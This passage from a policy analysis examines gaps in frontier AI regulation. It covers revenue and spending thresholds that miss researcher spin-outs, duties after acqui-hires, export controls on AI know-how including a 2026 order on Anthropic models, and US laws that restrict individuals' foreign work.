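| EU, general-purpose model | Yes | Yes |
| EU, presumption of systemic risk | Yes | Yes |
| ARI's joint test | No | Yes, once a year's training spending reaches $100 million |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test | No | No |

Only the European rules apply in the first year, because the firm chose to sell there. If it had released the model only in the United States, it would have spent $600 million without coming under any of these laws. The state laws start to apply to it in 2028, but they require little more than a short report on each frontier model and notice of serious incidents. The duty to have a safety framework can begin in 2029 at the earliest, and only if revenue in 2028 exceeds $500 million. Money from investors isn't revenue, so a lab that does research for years without a popular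 product may never reach the upper tier.

The $1 billion test doesn't cover the firm either, because the firm spends $1.2 billion in total but only $600 million in each calendar year, and the clause on planned spending applies only to the current year. This leaves a lot of computing capacity unsupervised. If $100 million a year goes on salaries and other costs, the remaining $500 million buys 250 million chip-hours, more than enough for three runs of 10²⁶ operations. A threshold of $500 million would cover the firm from its first year. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators could change the amount, but they want a high one so that small companies escape the burden and officials can concentrate on the largest developers.

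California may soon reconsider its test, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. The upper tier is meant for "well-resourced frontier developers", which surely includes a company with $1.2 billion in the bank. The department could recommend counting capital raised, or spending on computing, alongside revenue. It must also consider whether a firm can determine its status before it begins training and whether outsiders can verify that status. Capital raised meets both criteria fairly well.

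### Why tests of common control miss a spin-out

All three state laws count the revenue of a firm's affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a controller with it. If the forty researchers' old employer controlled their new firm, the old employer's revenue would put the new firm in the upper tier on the first day of its large run. An investment alone would not normally do this. Alphabet invested in Discovery Loop, for example, but a minority investor usually lacks control. The state laws give no percentage at which control begins.

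The other legal tools that Ball and Ramakrishnan mention don't help either, because they depend on a present connection between two companies, and a truly independent spin-out is connected to the old employer only through its founders' past. A court that pierces the corporate veil makes shareholders answer for a company's debts, usually because they abused its separate legal form, for instance by mixing its money with their own. The old employer is not a shareholder in the spin-out, so this doesn't apply to it. Companies' assets can be pooled in a bankruptcy only if the companies are related. The integrated enterprise test in labour law is based on shared management, operations, labour policy and ownership, and the spin-out shares none of these with the old employer.

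New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a group of people acting in concert. This could apply to two companies that cooperate to stay under a threshold, or to forty researchers who begin a training run before they incorporate. It wouldn't apply to two companies that compete.

American labour law offers a closer parallel in *NLRB v. Burns* (1972). The security company Burns had replaced a rival, Wackenhut, as the contractor guarding a Lockheed plant, and had hired 27 of Wackenhut's guards for its force of 42. Although the two companies had no common owner, the Supreme Court held that Burns had to bargain with the guards' union because most of its guards at the plant came from the unionised workforce. The Court also held that the terms of the old union contract did not bind Burns.

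So an employer can take on a duty by hiring another firm's workers, even if the two firms are unrelated. The comparison with AI has limits. The duty to bargain exists for the guards' own benefit, while a safety framework protects the public. The guards also kept doing the same job at the same plant, while a new lab may do quite different research. No court would extend the *Burns* rule to AI licensing by itself, but the case gives legislators a precedent for a trigger based on where a firm's staff came from.

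### Duties after an acqui-hire

In March 2024 Microsoft hired two co-founders of the AI start-up Inflection and most of its staff, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection continued under a new chief executive and turned to business customers. In July 2025 Google hired the chief executive of Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, and some of its researchers in a deal reportedly worth $2.4 billion that included a non-exclusive licence. The AI company Cognition bought the rest of Windsurf within days.

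Neither company was clearly a frontier developer in California's sense. Inflection said it trained Inflection-2 with about 10²⁵ operations, near the European threshold and a tenth of the American one. The deals still show what would happen to a frontier developer that made a similar one.

Under SB 53, anyone who "has trained" a frontier model is a frontier developer, so the old company keeps that status after its researchers leave. It must keep reporting incidents involving models that its remaining staff may barely understand. If the licence fee counts as revenue, a $650 million payment would by itself lift the company over the $500 million threshold for the upper tier the following year. The company would then have to write a safety framework, or keep following one, just after losing the people best able to do it.

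A spending trigger, by contrast, can release a company from its duties after the researchers leave, because its research spending falls. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording, the duties end after the first full calendar year in which the company neither spends nor plans to spend $1 billion. That seems more sensible, provided the company no longer holds dangerous models. If it does, its duty to secure them would end while they were still dangerous.

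The regulator might not learn about the deal from the company's filings. In New York and Illinois, a large developer must renew its disclosure statement when ownership of a frontier model changes or when the reported information changes materially. The statement lists owners, addresses and contacts, but not research or safety staff. A non-exclusive licence doesn't change who owns the model, so a company could lose its whole safety team without having to update its statement, unless a named contact was on the team. The Illinois regulator would probably find out at the next yearly audit, because the auditor must assess the company's internal controls and the senior staff responsible for them.

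One approach comes from competition law, which can treat the hiring of a team as a merger. In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team, together with the related agreements, was a merger it could review, and then cleared it. An AI statute could treat mass hires similarly, for instance by requiring a covered developer to notify the regulator when more than a tenth of its research or safety staff leave for the same employer within six months. Ordinary start-ups would not have to file anything.

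### Does the need for chips expose a new firm?

Defenders of entity-based rules can reply that the gap closes by itself, because it is hard to gather the money and chips for frontier work in secret. A firm that wants 32,000 chips for three months has to sign contracts with data centres and raise hundreds of millions of dollars from investors.

They are probably right that a serious spin-out would be easy to notice, but noticing a firm doesn't give a regulator any power over it. A California official could know about the forty researchers' $1.2 billion and still have no right under SB 53 to demand a safety framework. In the example, the first duty comes a year or more after the funding, and an experienced team with good AI agents could do a lot of research in that time.

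The chips are also available outside the leading labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the best-resourced developers, including the labs inside Google and Meta, together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Their share may rise a lot within a few years, which would make it harder for a newcomer to rent a large block of chips. For now, a newcomer with money can find plenty of chips, though finding 32,000 in one place may take some time.

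A leading model may not need a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which is a harder problem for the defence. OpenAI's o1-mini was an early example, and o3-mini followed within months. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that either model crossed that threshold, yet they report that o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding.

A large lab such as OpenAI remains a frontier developer if even one of its models has passed the threshold. A spin-out with no such model could train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, for about $70 million at the example's prices, and stay outside both tiers of all three state laws however capable the model turned out to be. It might not match the leading labs' models with that budget, since it would also need their methods and data, but a departing researcher might remember the methods. A regulator could also hardly judge from outside whether an unknown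 firm had passed the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that in 2025 outsiders did not know whether even OpenAI's full-size o1 and o3 had done so.

Chips still matter because the threshold applies to one model at a time, and a lab also needs computing power for experiments and for running its finished models. In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan expected that, for the time being, the computing power a model uses while answering would contribute about as much to its capabilities as training does. A firm working at the frontier therefore probably needs many chips over a year even if it never uses 10²⁶ operations on one model. This need supports a trigger based on a firm's total computing or research spending more than one based on its largest training run. It therefore supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's general approach, but not a threshold as high as $1 billion.

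Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that regulators have probably relied, without admitting it, on being able to watch a few leading companies. If progress comes less from ever larger pre-training runs, many more companies may produce frontier models, and regulators will need more than a general sense of which ones matter.

Euronews (2025) reports that CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Google, Apple and Amazon, called the European threshold "outdated" and wanted it raised. Raising it tenfold, to the American level, would remove the presumption of systemic risk from the forty researchers' first model. The systemic-risk rules would then apply to that model only if the Commission designated it individually.

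### Four ways to close the gap

The simplest change is to count planned spending over a longer period. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause already includes plans for the current calendar year. If it covered $1 billion over any 24 months, the forty researchers would come under it as soon as they adopted their budget. The regulator could check their plans in documents they had shown to investors. A firm could still write a budget for $990 million and revise it later, but it would then have to explain the revision.

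This would cost ordinary start-ups almost nothing, because very few plan to spend that much. It would mainly burden well-funded companies in neighbouring fields, such as robotics, which might need a lawyer to confirm that their research doesn't count as general-purpose AI. A lower threshold would affect more of them.

With **registration at founding**, the regulator would learn about a firm before it does any spending or training. New York's disclosure statement could serve as the form, since it requires only basic details such as names, addresses, contacts and owners of 5 percent or more. A small company might need a day to fill it in. But if every new AI firm had to register, the office would receive thousands of forms from businesses that only build products on other people's models, and it could easily miss the few important ones.

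The penalty would also need adjusting. New York can charge a large developer $1,000 for each day without a current statement. A year of penalties would total $365,000, which could close a three-person start-up but is about 0.03 percent of $1.2 billion. New York also divides the cost of its oversight among large developers, and a small firm's share could hurt it more than completing the form. A sensible version would apply only to firms that have raised, say, $100 million, charge them no fee until they meet the full trigger, and scale the penalty to their funding.

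A trigger based on **who the firm hires** addresses departures most directly. For example, a firm might come under the rules if at least half of its research staff had worked on a covered developer's frontier models in the past two years. The forty researchers' firm would meet this test on its first day. As in *Burns*, the share should be measured against the new employer's workforce, because the forty make up the whole firm but less than 1 percent of a field of 5,000.

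A trigger based on staff's past work at leading labs would cost ordinary start-ups more than any other option. A company with six researchers that makes medical software would come under frontier AI rules if three of them had come from Google DeepMind. Founders would see experience at a leading lab as a legal liability. Leading labs could hire the same people at no disadvantage because the rules already cover those labs, so the trigger would push talent towards the biggest companies. As a rough estimate, if 7 to 21 percent of 5,000 people leave their lab each year, and up to 40 percent of those go somewhere other than a large rival, between 140 and 420 people a year could bring this liability to another employer. The regulator would also need a list of who had worked on which model, which raises privacy problems.

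**Duties on compute providers** would move most of the work to the companies that rent out chips. These companies could be required to report any customer that rents more than a certain amount, which would reveal a large spin-out whatever its revenue. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a threshold for data centres at a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, as Caputo notes. That is about 100,000 chips rated at 10¹⁵ each, so the forty researchers' 32,000 chips would have fallen well below it. A threshold of 10,000 chips would include them, and a firm that stayed just under it would need more than nine months for a run of 10²⁶ operations.

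Such a rule would not affect most start-ups, because they rent far fewer chips. Some would have to explain what they use the chips for even if they train no models, because a popular app may need 10,000 chips just to answer its users. Customers might also dislike describing their plans to Google, Microsoft or Amazon, which rent out chips and develop competing models. Unless written to cover them, the rule would miss firms that own their chips, split their orders among several providers or rent abroad.

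A test that combined funding and hiring would avoid the worst problems of the hiring test. A firm could have to register and file a basic safety plan once it had raised $100 million and a quarter of its researchers had come from covered developers. The medical software company with three former DeepMind researchers would not have to file, but the forty researchers' firm would have to as soon as it received its funding. The full duties could begin when a firm's yearly spending on computing passed a set amount, whether or not any single training run reached 10²⁶ operations.

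## Do deemed-export rules stop know-how from leaving with a researcher?

Deemed-export rules mostly don't stop know-how from leaving with a researcher. American export law can require a company to get a licence before it shares certain technical information with a foreign employee, even inside the United States. Sharing the information counts as a "deemed export" to the employee's home country. The rule depends on what foreign nationals learn, whoever employs them, so it has no effect when an American researcher takes a secret from one American firm to another. The government also has not put AI companies' training methods on its list of controlled technology.

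### How the rule works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and information with both civilian and military uses. Under section 734.13, releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a deemed export. This definition excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs.

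A lab that hires a foreign researcher has to work out whether the information she needs counts as "technology" under the export rules. The law firm Mayer Brown's note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the statutory definition, which is information in any form that is necessary to develop, produce or use a commodity, software or other technology. The regulations replace "necessary" with "required", which for items on the control list covers only the part of the information peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. A blueprint or a spoken explanation can qualify, but a general ability to write good code can't.

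A deemed export also requires the lab to release the technology, either by letting the researcher inspect something that reveals it or by telling her about it in speech or writing. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for university staff, gives demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item or having potential access to it is not necessarily a release. An engineer may therefore receive technology by reading the training code or hearing over lunch how a colleague fixed a failed run, but not by just walking past a server.

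Deemed-export rules exempt American citizens, permanent residents, refugees and some other protected people (University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*). Everyone else is classed by the country where they most recently gained citizenship or permanent residence (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*). A Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Canada is therefore Canadian for this purpose. The separate rules for military technology are stricter. Boston College notes that they count every citizenship a person holds or has held, so the same person would also be Chinese under those rules.

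The last step is to ask whether the lab would need a licence to send that technology to that country. BIS publishes a list that sets licence requirements by type of technology and destination. Technology that isn't on the list usually needs no licence, unless the country is under embargo or the recipient or use is of special concern. If the lab needs a licence, it must get one before the release.

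An employer abroad can have a similar duty. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*, a firm in one country that has received controlled American technology may need a licence before sharing it with an employee from another country.

These duties fall on whoever releases the technology, regardless of size. Unlike any of the state AI laws, they place the same obligations on a spin-out with three employees as on Google.

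### Published information and fundamental research

The regulations don't apply to information made public without restriction, for instance in a journal, at an open conference or on a website. They also exclude the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them. Section 734.8 defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons.

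A university group writing a paper on a new training method can therefore discuss it freely with foreign students, but a company that plans to keep the same method secret can't rely on either exclusion. As the leading labs publish less, more of what their staff know becomes subject to the regulations, although sharing it still requires no licence unless BIS adds it to the list or the recipient is of special concern.

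The export rules exclude published information. If a researcher posts a former employer's secret method online, the rules no longer restrict anyone from passing it on, even though the researcher may well have broken a contract or trade-secret law by posting it.

### Four departures

Suppose BIS had listed a particular training method and required a licence to send it to China. It has not, but the assumption helps show which moves the rule could reach.

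The deemed-export rule exists for the case in which an American lab hires a Chinese citizen on a work visa. The lab needs a licence before it explains the method to her, and it must keep her away from the relevant code and meetings until the licence arrives. The requirement ends if she becomes a permanent resident.

**The same researcher goes home to Beijing.** She needs no licence to travel. If the lab had a licence for her, the law treated the method as exported to China on the day she learned it. American technology remains subject to the regulations abroad, so she might need permission to share the method with a new employer, and sharing it might breach a condition of the original licence. But to enforce these restrictions, BIS would first have to find out about a conversation that took place in Beijing.

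**An American citizen joins an American spin-out.** She can explain the whole method to her American colleagues without a licence, because nothing crosses a border and none of them is a foreign person. This would be true whatever the list covered. The spin-out would need a licence to share the method with any Chinese citizens on its staff, wherever the method came from.

Suppose an American citizen leaves a US company to join a lab in China. While she worked in the United States, her employer could tell her anything without an export licence. If she explains a method she learned there to colleagues in China, she is exporting it herself and needs a licence, even if she does so by video call from California. Separate US-person controls may also limit the work she can do for the lab.

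| Move | Licence needed if BIS had listed the method? | Licence needed now? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese citizen joins a US lab | Yes, by the lab | Usually not |
| She returns to China | Possibly, if she passes it on | Usually not |
| US citizen joins a US spin-out | No | No |
| US citizen joins a Chinese lab | Yes, by the researcher | Usually not |

The main exception in the last column comes from the Entity List, BIS's list of organisations that need special permission to receive American goods and technology. BIS added Zhipu, a Chinese developer of large language models, in January 2025. Sharing technology with a company on the list can require a licence even if the technology itself is not on a control list, so a researcher who took a lab's unpublished methods to Zhipu could break the law today.

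The deemed-export rule does not cover the American spin-out because it restricts foreign access to know-how and does not regulate safety practices, as an entity-based AI rule would. A firm with no foreign staff can comply fully with export law without a licence or a safety framework.

### The control on model weights

The American government has controlled exports of AI chips since 2022. It first tried to control models in January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule created a new entry on the control list, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). It did not apply to developers that publish their weights.

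BIS chose to control weights because it thought the rest of a model was harder to protect and less worth protecting. It reasoned that basic architectures and supporting code are often public, or that competitors can reverse engineer them more easily than they can train new weights. That is a sensible reason to control weights, but it means that the most ambitious American control on AI models so far left out the algorithmic secrets that a departing researcher remembers.

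Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The announcement did not repeal the rule, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. A year later the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO decided that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

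The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the framework, which it said it had never enforced, in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The change removed entry 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The November rule deals with computing power instead. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it uses advanced American chips to provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s. At 40 percent of their rated speed, that many chips would take about ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but less than an hour to complete 10²¹, which is enough for about half of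 the innovations Barnett studied. A researcher who joined a Chinese company could therefore still test ideas on rented chips outside China, but the company would struggle to rent enough to train a frontier model.

### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

Commerce used export controls against AI models more forcefully on 12 June, when Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to provide its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, anywhere. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with cybersecurity tasks blocked. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times based on a copy of the letter, quotes wording that expressly includes deemed exports.

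Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as covering "foreign national Anthropic employees", and Mayer Brown reads it the same way. Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it switched off both models for every customer that evening.

Two weeks later, Lutnick eased the order. His letter of 26 June allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. He withdrew all remaining restrictions on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. His announcement, quoted in Fox Business'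 *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, again mentioned deemed exports by name. Anthropic's foreign staff had needed a licence for 14 days for Mythos 5 and 18 days for Fable 5.

The legal basis was weak in places. Commerce relied partly on a power to stop technology reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Freifeld, reporting for Reuters, confirms that Lutnick cited this risk. Yet the order also applied to Canadians, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using those grounds against every foreign person. Such letters are normally narrower. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce often sends them privately to tell a chip company that it needs a licence to deal with a particular customer in China.

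Lawyers also doubted that using a model over the internet is a release of technology. A customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. Mayer Brown points out that BIS published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 treating remote use of software as something other than an export. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access. Commerce might respond that a foreign company can train its own model on thousands of these answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard essay argues that this is unpersuasive because engineers can also laboriously recover source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code.

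These doubts apply less to researchers than to customers. The Harvard essay makes an exception for employees who work directly with the weights, because that access is probably a release. If Commerce sent another letter, a lab would find it harder to argue that the law doesn't cover its foreign research staff than that it doesn't cover its foreign customers.

No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in June but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce could presumably act as quickly again. Since then the administration has used a voluntary framework for new models, which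 was still unpublished when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) examined it in October.

At present, a lab needs no special licence to let foreign staff work on these models, and no entry on the control list covers model weights. Even at its strictest, the June order applied only to two finished models. A foreign researcher who lost access to Mythos 5 on 12 June kept whatever she had learned about training it, and an American colleague could have left with the same knowledge to found a company.

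### How well does the rule work?

Nobody can measure how much know-how the rule has kept in the country, and the best public figures on licensing are old. In a 2002 review, GAO found that Commerce had approved 822 applications for deemed-export licences in fiscal year 2001 and rejected three. The rule may have stopped some transfers despite this 99.6 percent approval rate, because companies may not apply for people they expect the government to refuse. Commerce also attached security conditions to almost every licence, but its staff did not regularly visit companies to check compliance, partly because officials had other priorities and partly because some conditions were hard to enforce.

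GAO also looked at how Commerce found employers that had not applied. Officials had screened thousands of visa applications from people overseas and picked out 160 cases to investigate, but had no system for tracking the outcomes. They did not screen people already in the country who were changing to a work visa. GAO called for improvements again in 2011. That year, the immigration service began requiring employers to certify, on the petition for common types of skilled-worker visa, whether they needed an export licence for the person. Companies therefore have to consider the question when they hire, but they still decide for themselves whether a licence is needed.

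The rule has led to some penalties. The California equipment maker Intevac paid $115,000 in 2014 to settle allegations that it had released controlled technology to a Russian employee without a licence. J. Reece Roth, a University of Tennessee professor, received a four-year prison sentence in 2009 under the stricter law on military technology, after he gave Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to data from an Air Force drone project.

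In both cases the restricted information was specific enough for investigators to identify, and there was a record of who had worked with it. Most of what an AI researcher tells a new colleague would be much harder to reconstruct. An AI lab could log access to its weights and code, so the rule might work fairly well for those, but it would be much less useful for advice about which experiments to skip.

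### Skill, nationality and foreign staff

Critics of a deemed-export rule for AI can object that its definition of technology doesn't include general skill. BIS could respond by specifying particular methods to control. If a public list would reveal too much, BIS could name the methods in a private letter to each company, as it did with Anthropic's models. This could work for a distinctive training algorithm, but knowing which ideas fail at full scale is probably not "peculiarly responsible" for any level of performance. A broader definition would cover that knowledge, but would also make it hard for foreign engineers to know what they could say in a job interview.

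Nationality is a crude guide to who will pass on a secret. Klaus Fuchs, the Los Alamos spy, was born in Germany but became a British subject in 1942, so a test of most recent citizenship would have classed him as a citizen of a close wartime ally. The Commerce Department's inspector general criticised this test in 2004 and recommended using country of birth as well. BIS asked for comments on the idea in 2005 and dropped it the next year, after universities and companies objected. A country-of-birth test would have flagged Fuchs, but it would also flag engineers who left China or Iran as small children.

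Defenders can point to Abdul Qadeer Khan. Under a rule like the American one, his Dutch employer would have needed permission before it let a Pakistani citizen see controlled centrifuge designs, and officials might have asked the right questions. Citizenship is relevant because it helps indicate where people are likely to go if they leave and which government can put pressure on them or their relatives, but it is a weak predictor by itself. Most of the leading Chinese researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang traced had stayed in the United States. In 2007, an advisory committee to Commerce proposed a fuller assessment that would have considered a person's past countries of residence and activities alongside citizenship. It would fit the risk better, but it would put ordinary employees through something close to a security clearance.

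The rule could seriously disrupt American labs because so many of their researchers come from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 people with undergraduate degrees from Chinese universities made up 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions, slightly more than those with American undergraduate degrees. Many of them will have since become permanent residents or citizens, whom the rule would not cover. The rest might have to stop work while their employer waited for a licence.

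The government can reduce this burden by exempting existing staff. When BIS introduced controls on quantum computing in 2024, it issued a general licence that let companies share much of the technology with foreign employees but required reporting for those from countries such as China. Lutnick's letter of 26 June made a similar concession for Anthropic. These exemptions keep laboratories running, but they allow the transfer of know-how that the rule was meant to prevent, and the government gets little more than a record of who received the technology.

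Refusing the licence could also lead a researcher to take her skills abroad. If she can't do her job in California, a lab in Paris or Beijing can hire her and use the general skills that the rule doesn't control.

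## Which laws already bind the person instead of the employer?

Several American laws limit what a person may do for foreign governments and weapons programmes, whoever employs her. They could stop an AI researcher from taking certain jobs abroad, but most would not affect one who joins a start-up at home. The main exception is the law on nuclear secrets, which applies to anyone who has them. British financial regulators vet individuals and make employers pass on records of their conduct, but only among licensed firms.

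### Helping foreign weapons programmes and chipmakers

While the deemed-export rule restricts information that a foreigner receives, the US-person control restricts help that "US persons" give, even if no American technology is involved. US persons are citizens, permanent residents and refugees, along with American companies and anyone physically in the United States. They need a licence from BIS to "support" foreign work on missiles or on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to support military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries (section 744.6 of the export regulations, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, Code of Federal Regulations). Support includes any job that the person knows may assist one of these activities.

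Suppose an American joins a Beijing lab that she knows is building a model for Chinese military intelligence. She needs a licence even if she has never worked for an American AI company, and BIS would review her application with a presumption of denial. She doesn't need one if she has no reason to think the lab builds anything except consumer chatbots. In May 2025 BIS confirmed in a policy statement that the licence requirement can cover helping to train AI models for military intelligence. BIS can also notify a particular person that her work requires a licence.

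In October 2022 BIS extended the control to advanced chip-making in China, reasoning that such work could support weapons programmes. The rule took effect in stages between 7 and 21 October, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). Within about a week, the equipment makers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research were withdrawing staff from the memory-chip company YMTC or preparing to, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren’t going to work the same* (2022) reports that American equipment makers pulled support staff from almost every Chinese chip plant they served, including SMIC's and CXMT's.

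The regulations also restricted sales of the machines, so these companies had other reasons to leave. The Dutch company ASML provides better evidence about the personal rule. It reportedly told its American employees and green-card holders to stop serving customers in China, directly or indirectly, according to RANE's *The U.S. Deals China's Semiconductor Sector With Its Biggest Blow Yet* (2022). The evidence about Americans who worked for the Chinese chipmakers themselves is weaker. *The Impact of Newly Added US Sanctions on the Chinese Semiconductor Sector*, by the consultancy IDTechEx, relays reports that they resigned one after another.

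Employers did most of the enforcing. A large equipment maker has lawyers who read new regulations, and it risks its business if it ignores the rules, so it calls its staff home. A researcher who has just joined a small foreign lab may not have an employer with the same legal staff or incentive to comply.

As of August 2026, the chip clause covers Americans who authorise or make deliveries to advanced chip plants, or who service the equipment there. Transport Topics' *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory*, a version of the Bloomberg story, had described a broader ban on Chinese companies "employing American citizens without a license". The clause excludes clerical work and anything not directly tied to supplying or servicing specific items, so an American who only designs chips in Shanghai may not need a licence. It also exempts Americans who work for companies based in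 the United States or allied countries, unless a Chinese entity holds a majority stake. ASML's American engineers would now qualify for that exemption but would lose it if they moved to a Chinese competitor, so this is one of the few American rules that a change of employer can trigger.

BIS could go further under its existing powers. In December 2022, Congress let it control Americans' work for foreign "military, security, and intelligence services". The law had previously mentioned only military intelligence (State Department, 2024). In July 2024, BIS proposed rules to use the new power, but section 744.6 still lists only military intelligence. Even the wider power would not cover work for an ordinary commercial lab.

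### Nuclear expertise

The US Department of Energy regulates help to foreign nuclear programmes under Part 810 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule applies to everyone subject to American jurisdiction, including individuals, and covers civilian work such as designing reactors and enriching uranium. A person can usually start helping with ordinary reactor technology in a country on an approved list and file a report within 30 days. Help to other countries needs specific permission, as does help with enrichment or reprocessing anywhere.

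Part 810 is unusual because it expressly covers tacit knowledge. Its definition of "assistance" includes instruction, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting. A retired engineer may therefore need permission to tell a foreign team why its design keeps failing, even if the engineer brings no documents. Published information and the results of fundamental research are exempt.

An American employer that wants to give a foreign engineer access to the most sensitive technology must also send the department her work history and a list of every country where she has lived for more than six months. The engineer must sign a promise never to use the technology for nuclear explosives or any military purpose, and the promise still applies after she leaves the job. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules can face ten years in prison, or life if they meant to injure the United States or aid a foreign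 nation.

In the best-known prosecution, Allen Ho, an American nuclear engineer, recruited US-based experts to advise a Chinese state-owned reactor company without permission. He received 24 months in prison and a $20,000 fine in 2017, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison*. The conspiracy began in 1997, nearly two decades before his indictment.

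The case came to light partly because one of the experts, Ching Ning Guey, who worked for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, admitted to its inspector general that he had supplied sensitive information. The company then called the FBI, according to King's College London's *US engineer sentenced in nuclear espionage case* (2017). CNN (2017) described the prosecution as rare. A rule on advice can evidently go unenforced for years, even in an industry as closely watched as nuclear power.

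### Foreign armies and former spies

American arms-export rules require permission to provide a "defense service" to a foreign person. *Defense service*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines the term to cover help with making or using military equipment, and any military training or advice to foreign forces. Individuals need permission too, under 2020 guidance described by WorldECR (2020). An AI researcher who helped a foreign army adapt a model for its missiles would very likely need permission, but one who helped a foreign commercial lab train a general-purpose model probably would not.

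These rules featured in the case of Project Raven. Reuters reported in 2019 that more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives had worked for the United Arab Emirates on a hacking programme whose targets included journalists and human rights activists. One of them, Lori Stroud, told Reuters about it. In September 2021, three of the men involved agreed to pay about $1.7 million to avoid prosecution on charges that included providing defense services without a licence.

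Congress then strengthened the law on former intelligence staff. Previously, employees with access to the most sensitive intelligence had to report foreign-government jobs for two years after leaving, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs*. Under section 3073a of title 50 of the U.S. Code, as amended in 2022, people who leave designated posts may never do security-related work for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba or Syria. They must wait 30 months before doing it for any other foreign government, and must report all such jobs every year with no end date. Wilful violations carry up to five years in prison.

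The law treats a company as part of a foreign government if that government directs it or provides most of its funding. A former intelligence officer could therefore need a waiver to do security work for an American start-up that gets most of its funding from a foreign sovereign wealth fund. For the United Arab Emirates, which is not one of the six countries, the ban lasts only two and a half years.

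This law gives people better notice than the other American rules do. A directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *Requirements for Certain Employment Activities by Former Intelligence Community Employees*, requires written notice to anyone about to take a designated post. That person then has between 30 and 60 days to opt out of the post and its restrictions.

### Secrets that bind whoever holds them

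The Atomic Energy Act protects "Restricted Data", which means all data on the design of nuclear weapons, the production of their fuel, or the use of that fuel to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* (2016) applies to anyone who has the data, "lawfully or unlawfully", and sets a penalty of up to ten years in prison for passing it on with reason to believe it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A companion provision forbids current and former government staff, contractors and licensees' employees to give the data to anyone who lacks authorisation. A weapons scientist who joined a domestic start-up therefore could not share the data with her new colleagues unless they had clearance.

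The law applies even if nobody has stamped a document as classified. Information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government, under a theory that *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979) calls unique. The government has used its power over private inventions cautiously. In 2001 it classified parts of SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium that an Australian company had developed, but the owners agreed not to contest the decision (Secrecy News, 2001). Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information (*Can information generated by private entities*, Code of Federal Regulations).

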